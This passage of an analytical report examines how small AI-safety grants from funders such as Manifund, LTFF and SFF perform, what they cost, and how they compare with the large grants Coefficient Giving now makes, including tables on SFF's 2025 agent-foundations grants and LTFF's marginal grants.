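Richardson worried that Epoch's benchmark might speed up AI progress, and that too little information was public for anyone to tell. He thought donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own projects could give to them directly. SaferAI seemed to be growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leaders could manage. Gleave stood by his grant because few groups had gained any influence on EU AI policy and SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

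Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, stressed that the money may have been well spent. He objected that each grant was large, went to an organisation that already had funding, and came from a single, very busy regrantor. In those cases the small funder adds little, because a larger funder or a direct donor could have funded the same work.

Some of Manifund's successes have the same features. Apollo had already raised $2 million. Hendrycks objected to Richardson's choice of AI Frontiers, which had launched only two weeks earlier, and suggested that the WMDP grant would be a better test because it was similar and had had more time to show results. A year later, Manifund listed WMDP as a success. A grant can therefore count as a hit even if it is a poor example of what the funder contributed, because lists of hits usually record only what the recipient achieved.

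The same review includes a small case in which a first grant attracted a second funder without leading to anything much larger, though it would be odd to call the result a failure. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors gave $9,000. Within months, Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after an employee saw the project in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey came out but drew about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less enthusiastic about the grant in hindsight than Richardson. Leech kept the surplus for the next edition.

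### Why lists of hits can't give a rate

Manifund had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rank all its past regrants, and the six hits Manifund published are Claude's top five and eighth choices. Dividing the seven recipients by the 201 projects that regrantors have backed gives 3.5%. LTFF's four featured grants out of more than 820 give about 0.5%. Neither number means much, because the funders chose how many hits to list and nobody checked whether the next 20 grants were nearly as good or complete failures.

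Some small grants were not meant to start new projects. In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $50,000 to Ought, a non-profit trying to apply alignment ideas to real products, which it had also funded in the previous round. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) explains that Ought was mainly short of people to hire, and that the fund wanted to reduce Ought's dependence on two other donors. Whether Ought later grew is therefore weak evidence of LTFF's ability to seed projects, and counting this grant alongside seed grants would mix different purposes.

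Funders also collect less information than they could. Manifund acknowledged in its review of 2023 that regrantors and recipients had little contact after the money went out, and LTFF's managers expected to look back at a grant mainly when the same person applied again. This approach misses people who gave up and people who did so well that they no longer needed LTFF. Sempere thought reviews could be largely automated using the reports grantees already submit.

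LTFF has re-examined its own choices in one limited way. Bergal (2023), in *April 2023*, calculated that the stricter standard it adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. This calculation relies on the managers' scores at the time of application, so it doesn't show whether those grants turned out worse than the rest, which would have been a useful test of the managers' judgement.

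Private grants are also missing from the public record. LTFF left 11% of its grant money unreported from January 2022 to April 2023. If that was also 11% of its grants, and 10% of the public grants succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 9% (if every private grant failed) to 20% (if every one succeeded). Neither extreme is likely, but when successes are rare, a small number of hidden grants can change the rate a lot. Leaving them out could bias the estimate in either direction, because people may want privacy for sensitive and important work or because they don't want a disappointing project on record.

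A fund's grant record can leave out proposals it refers to other funders. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that LTFF passed two proposals, worth $120,000, to private funders. If either proposal became a success, LTFF deserves some credit for finding it, but a count of LTFF's grants would not include it.

Outside evaluators haven't filled these gaps. Giving What We Can's 2023 assessment of LTFF concentrated on how the fund chose grants. The organisation writes in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight candidates and would have preferred to complete several evaluations of funders in this area in 2026. No survey of small-grant recipients from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, so the best evidence about what recipients did next still comes from funders, their grantees and Sempere's 2021 search.

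Manifund has tested a scheme that would require someone to evaluate past projects. Investors pay for a project at the start in return for shares, and a funder later buys the shares of projects that turned out well. In the first round, in 2023, 20 forecasting projects shared a prize pool of $30,000. Manifund found it hardest to persuade funders to pay for work that already existed. EA Funds takes a simpler approach with LTFF's successor, promising quarterly reports that assess impact. The reports will also cover private grants, so they should narrow the range above, but readers will have to trust EA Funds' judgement of those grants.

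## Whether small grants add up to a workable budget

Most of the groups that grew after a small first grant soon had several funders. Neuronpedia later drew on four, and Timaeus had at least five before it merged into Resolution. The yearly total of all its grants is what matters to a recipient, though the same amount can be less useful when it arrives in small grants.

### How small grants lose value

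Salaries are the largest fixed cost of most projects. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that trains people to work in AI safety, advertises generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), about $35,000, would pay a $200,000 salary for about nine weeks.

People who live on grants also need more than an employee's pay. In the payout report that Bergal introduced in 2023, Oliver Habryka argues that self-employed people should earn about 20–40% more, because they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On $80,000 that adds $16,000 to $32,000 a year. Much of this money would be spent anyway, since an employer would also pay for insurance and taxes. The avoidable part is the administration, which ten people on ten grants each do for themselves.

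Researchers on short grants soon have to fundraise again. LTFF took an average of 54 days to reply to applications, so a researcher renewing a four-month stipend would have to apply after only about ten weeks of work to hear back before it ended. With the median reply time of 29 days, the researcher could wait three months. A full round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months, so the researcher would have to apply there before the four-month grant began.

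A series of short grants can still lead to a larger one. LTFF gave the alignment researcher Alexander Turner $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, the last to top up a research fellowship. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a full year, plus about $115,000 for a team he led. Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, had never been excited by Turner's research directions, but the work kept turning out better than he expected, and he ranked the grants among the fund's best of recent years. The small grants had built up the evidence for a large one, although all of them came from the same funder.

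Evaluation costs money as well. Joel Becker's first eight regrants took him about seven hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $700 per grant, or 14% of a $5,000 grant, 2% of a $35,000 grant and less than 0.1% of a $1 million grant. A fund can spread some of this cost across many grants. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023) puts LTFF's fair share of EA Funds' operating costs at $400,000 a year, about 3% of the $12 million a year it wanted to give away. The percentage is low partly because the managers spent so little time on each application, which left applicants with long waits. EA Funds argues for pooling donations for the same reason, since a donor acting alone pays nearly the full overhead on every grant.

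The last cause, and the hardest to see in a budget, is that funders who decide separately can leave a project with only part of what it needs, even when each of them is generous. The invented research group introduced at the start produces 50 points on $400,000 a year but only 20 on $300,000. If one funder can pay the whole $400,000 and agrees 70% of the time, the group produces 35 points on average. If four funders would each give $100,000, and each independently agrees 70% of the time, the expected money is still $280,000. But all four agree only 24% of the time, and the average result falls to 22 points.

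With four funders, the group's chance of getting nothing drops from 30% to under 1%, which matters a good deal to people deciding whether to leave a job. If an agenda has diminishing returns from the first dollar, splitting the money would do no harm and might help.

Funders who watch one another may wait for someone else to pay, as Manifund's regrantors did with Timaeus. Zhang and Parikh describe a related problem with the fixed grants that LTFF used to receive from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. If LTFF raised an extra dollar from the public, Open Philanthropy might respond by giving a dollar less, so the public's money would in effect fund Open Philanthropy's other projects. Lightcone Commons tries to remove the reason to wait by automatically splitting the cost of each project among the funders who want it.

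### Agent foundations in SFF's 2025 round

The seven grants that could count as agent foundations are a useful test because theorists need little equipment. The table also lists any speculation grant the recipient had already been awarded and the charity that receives the money, both taken from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results.

| Recipient | Recommended | Speculation grant | Receiving charity |
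|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), technical research | $165,000 | $20,000 | Ashgro |
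| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | $50,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | none | Ashgro |
| Total | $1,667,000 | $630,000 | |

This grouping is a judgement, because SFF describes most of these grants only as general support for a person or programme. AFFINE's algorithm design may be a separate line of work, and without it the total is $1.59 million. A wider grouping could add three neighbouring projects: Live Theory, the Topos Institute and PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. That would bring the total to $3.03 million, but $1.08 million of it, almost all for PIBBSS, depends on the three raising matching donations. The unconditional funding would rise only to about $1.95 million.

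Only about $1.05 million of the $1.67 million in the table was new money from this round. The rest was earlier speculation grants. The round added $158,000 to the $540,000 that Wentworth, Lorell and Payor together had already been awarded. If they had spent part of the early money before the results came out, the recommendation covers less than a year of future work.

A single budget of $1.67 million would be respectable. It would pay for eight to nine people for a year at the roughly $193,000 each that Timaeus budgeted, slightly more than the five to eight that several studies of team size favour. Theorists who need little computing might cost $100,000 to $150,000 each, so the same money would pay for 11 to 16 of them.

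Whether the seven grants are workable as separate budgets depends on whether the threshold applies to a person or to an organisation. Six of them would each pay one theorist $100,000 for a year, which meets the threshold for an individual. Only the Eisenstat programme could employ three people at Timaeus's rate, and none could employ five. Most would struggle to replace a member who left.

Some of these researchers do share costs and ideas. Wentworth and Lorell write together and use the same host charity. Ashgro handles all or part of four of the seven grants, so the recipients don't each need a legal entity and a bookkeeper. MIRI has also shared costs. LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy, who leads CORAL, $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half.

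Other evidence points to separate efforts. Habryka, who approved Kosoy's grant, wrote that her work was dense and that he had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied mainly on positive references and the quality of her contributions to other discussions. Habryka isn't a specialist in her mathematics, but if an interested reader can't find someone to explain the work, it is also hard for a neighbouring researcher to build on.

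Merging the seven might not help. John Wentworth recalls in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that for years grantmakers had mostly told him they were short of promising people and projects, not money. If that was also true of agent foundations, one larger organisation would have much the same researchers.

The most reasonable description is one small field with enough money for a year or so, made up of people who mostly cleared their own thresholds. It still falls short of critical mass because all seven grants came from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, in a single round, and SFF doesn't tell recipients what to expect the next year. Support within the round was fairly broad, with $634,000 from the Main Track, $691,000 from the Freedom Track and $342,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so it didn't depend on one enthusiastic recommender.

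### Matching pledges

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 partly to reduce that kind of dependence. An applicant can ask for some of its funding as a pledge to match outside donations, at a rate it chooses. For every dollar the applicant raises, SFF's funder adds 25 cents at 0.25x, $1 at 1x, and $4 at 4x.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how a match also improves an applicant's position in the round. The software works through these steps:

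1. It calculates how much each applicant would get if nobody had asked for a match, and how much the recommenders value that money.
2. It calculates the value again, this time including the outside donations needed to claim the match and allowing for the share of the pledge that the applicant probably won't claim.
3. It divides the second value by the first, which gives a leverage multiplier. Applicants without a match have a multiplier of 1.
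4. It multiplies every recommender's curve for the applicant by that number and runs the whole allocation again.

Suppose a recommender values a group's first four steps of $50,000 at 10, 6, 3 and 1, and the group would get $100,000 without a match. That $100,000 is worth 16. With a 1x match on the full amount, the group would also raise $100,000 elsewhere, and the total of $200,000 is worth 20, so the multiplier is 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25. The group's first $50,000 now counts as 12.5, which puts it ahead of a rival whose first step the recommender values at 12. With a 4x match, the group would need to raise only $25,000 elsewhere, which is worth 1.5 (half of the third step), so the multiplier would be about 1.09.

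The boost from matching is largest for applicants that recommenders think could use a lot more money. If every step of funding were worth 10 however much the group already had, a 1x match would double its score and a 0.25x match would multiply it by five. A group gains little if the value of extra money falls steeply. None of the seven agent foundations grants carried a match, so those researchers competed with a multiplier of 1 against organisations whose scores the software had raised. A lone theorist rarely has a fundraiser or a list of donors.

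In 2025 SFF recommended $8.83 million in new matching pledges to 29 recipients, plus $0.88 million that it had previously awarded as speculation grants. Together these made up 28% of the round. The median recommendation for the 29 recipients, including the unconditional part, was $378,000, compared with about $240,000 for all recipients in the table. Of the 29, 22 chose the 1x rate.

From the rates they chose, claiming the full $8.83 million would take about $15.4 million from other donors. More than half of that, $9.1 million, would have to go to the four organisations that chose 0.25x:

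- FAR.AI, which needed $2.9 million;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, with $2.8 million;
- Lightcone Infrastructure, with $2 million;
- the Effective Institutions Project, with $1.4 million.

FAR.AI's case suggests that some of this leverage is only nominal. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters. SFF's rules exclude money from the round's own funder but accept donations from any other foundation, including those promised before SFF announced the match, as long as the cash arrives afterwards. The donor doesn't need to know that the match exists. FAR.AI could therefore have met its $2.9 million target with a tenth of what larger funders had already committed, and the matching pledge may not have brought in any extra money.

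FAR.AI's numbers also show how small a small funder's share becomes once an organisation has grown. SFF's $919,000 is about 3% of the $30 million, and the $200,000 that came without a matching condition is under 1%. FAR.AI still lists SFF among its principal supporters. It plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and it argues that having several funders helps it stay independent and survive a change in any one of them. Both benefits are real, but a funder that supplies 3% can't replace a large one that leaves. FAR.AI doesn't publish the other funders' shares, so readers can't tell whether it depends heavily on one of them.

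A match probably does more for an organisation that relies on many private donors. MIRI had to raise $1.39 million by the end of 2025 to claim its full pledge at 1x, and its supporters knew that each dollar they gave would be matched. Even there, the match doesn't guarantee a workable budget, because SFF pays out on partial success as long as the matching money comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter. A pledge that pays only if the recipient reaches a target would better suit a group that needs a minimum budget to start, because no donor would be paying for a team that can't. But a group just short of its target would get nothing.

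The last of the 2025 deadlines passed on 30 September 2026, and it is unclear how much the recipients have claimed.

### When the money ran short in 2023

In 2022 Bergal expected that small donors would not be enough for LTFF and that it would depend mainly on larger funders. Open Philanthropy supplied 40–45% of the fund's money that year. FTX collapsed in November, which removed another large source of money for the field, and LTFF raised the average score needed for a grant, on its scale of −5 to +5, from 2.0 to 2.5, then to 2.9 by August 2023.

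By early July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. Turner's $220,000 grant was among those it had approved but not yet paid. Some applicants didn't know that grants were on hold, and one who had applied in April reported getting no answer to two emails over four months.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes what the fund could support at different budgets. The fund's managers ranked six months of real applications by score, then combined some of them into fictional grants.

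| Budget for six months | Average score needed | A fictional grant that this budget adds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year of interpretability research by someone with a PhD |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to move into agent foundations, after an earlier grant without much result |
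| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 to present a paper that the managers thought had little impact |

Zhang also describes a typical borderline applicant, a student or new graduate from a leading university whose mentor likes the project but whose evaluators don't. He thought the median case would pass at a threshold of 2.0 and narrowly fail at 2.5. The first grants to disappear were therefore the most speculative ones to people without a track record, the kind that are supposed to make small funders worthwhile. These may also have been the worst grants, in which case the shortage did little harm.

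Stronger applications were held up too. In late August, Zhang and Parikh calculated that LTFF wanted $6.2 million over the next six months and could expect $2.1 million. Many people finishing MATS had applied for money to continue their projects. Habryka described these applications as urgent and of higher quality than usual, and he thought the next $1.3 million to the fund would be among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. He was a manager of the fund and was asking for money, though he also listed his reservations about the fund.

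The shortage partly eased within two weeks of the appeal. Open Philanthropy had replaced its fixed support with a temporary offer of $2 for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. By 13 September, the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang then judged that it was no longer very short of money for the next six months. But $3.3 million is just over half of $6.2 million. The remainder comes to about $480,000 a month over six months, close to the gap of $450,000 a month that *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* attributes to Zhang in the same month. Two-thirds of the $3.3 million came from Open Philanthropy, the large funder that LTFF was trying to depend on less.

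The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) money more than doubled in 2023, while LTFF was holding grants back, so small funders did not all run short together. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $18.1 million for 2022 and $42.3 million for 2023, including Lightspeed Grants. But the extra $24 million was far less than the $100 million that FTX's Future Fund had spent in six months of 2022. SFF also gives mainly to organisations, so little of its growth would have reached someone seeking $40,000 to continue a project after MATS. Open Philanthropy could have paid for many of the held grants, but it had no open call for such work at the time.

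News of the funding shortage spread poorly. Wentworth, whose own grant came from LTFF, wrote in July that the field had gone from lacking projects to lacking money within a month or two, and said this was mostly word of mouth. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes a researcher who had spent about six months deciding whether to do alignment research or take a well-paid job and donate. None of the people the researcher consulted had mentioned that money was scarce. LTFF's appeal raised $1.1 million within two weeks of giving donors exact figures, which suggests that part of the problem was that donors hadn't heard about the shortage.

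### The case for fewer, larger and faster grants

Unlike small-grant funds, Coefficient Giving has moved toward larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the laboratory that pioneered AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what Epoch received in the previous four years. It encourages its strongest grantees to plan for more computing and competitive salaries.

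One of Coefficient Giving's reasons is speed. It thinks AI could transform society within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It also expects other donors to start giving large sums and wants organisations to be ready to use the money well. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

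Its other reason is that it has too few staff, whose time it calls the main limit on what it can achieve. Kairos received $50 million for two years, which would pay for about 1,450 grants of LTFF's average size. Based on Habryka's estimate of LTFF's staffing, its managers spent roughly 11 hours on each grant they made, so those grants would take about 16,500 hours, or eight people working full-time for a year. A foundation with plenty of money but too few grantmakers would be foolish to spend their time on small grants instead of large ones.

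This argument is about the foundation's costs and doesn't settle whether the 1,450 small grants would achieve more than Kairos. Large grants also reduce the number of independent judgements in the field. Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A mistaken rejection by a foundation of that size is harder for an applicant to recover from than one by LTFF.

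EA Funds replies in the launch post for the Transformative AI Fund that "larger checks to established organizations presuppose the initial small checks". Kairos fits this fairly well. It started in mid-2024 and still had three staff in January 2026. By then, before the $50 million arrived, it had taken over SPAR, a research training programme, and expanded a scheme for university groups from 15 organisers a term to more than 100. It now has 12 staff and wants 18 by the end of the year. Kairos doesn't say in its announcement who paid for its first year or how much it cost, so this is evidence for starting small but not necessarily for small-grant funds.

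Coefficient Giving can also make the first grant itself. Through its new Project Tailwind, it looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety organisations, and it sees many candidates among the staff of leading AI companies. These people already have a track record, much as Resolution's founders did. EA Funds' argument is stronger for founders without one, because funders are unlikely to risk $10 million on them.

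The reply also gives no estimate of how many small grants are needed to produce candidates for large ones. Perhaps fifty well-chosen first grants could produce several organisations a year for Coefficient Giving to fund, or it might take five hundred. EA Funds describes early-stage funding as often "all-or-nothing", which suggests how large the small grants should be. If that is right, a small fund should pay the full cost of a small project, and giving ten projects half of what they need would be a poor way to spread its risk.

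Between its first $150,000 and a foundation's $20 million, a group must employ several people before it has much to show. Coefficient Giving funds some groups at that stage, and gave Timaeus $1.6 million in 2025. The Transformative AI Fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. Of the funders covered here, SFF is the main one that regularly makes grants of intermediate size, and Tallinn supplies most of its money.

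Large grants have started to pay for small ones. Kairos will use part of its $50 million for an incubator for new organisations, due to open in early 2027, and Resolution has set aside some of its grant for regranting. People with untested ideas may find more places to apply, but much of the money will come from Coefficient Giving, as it did at LTFF in 2022.
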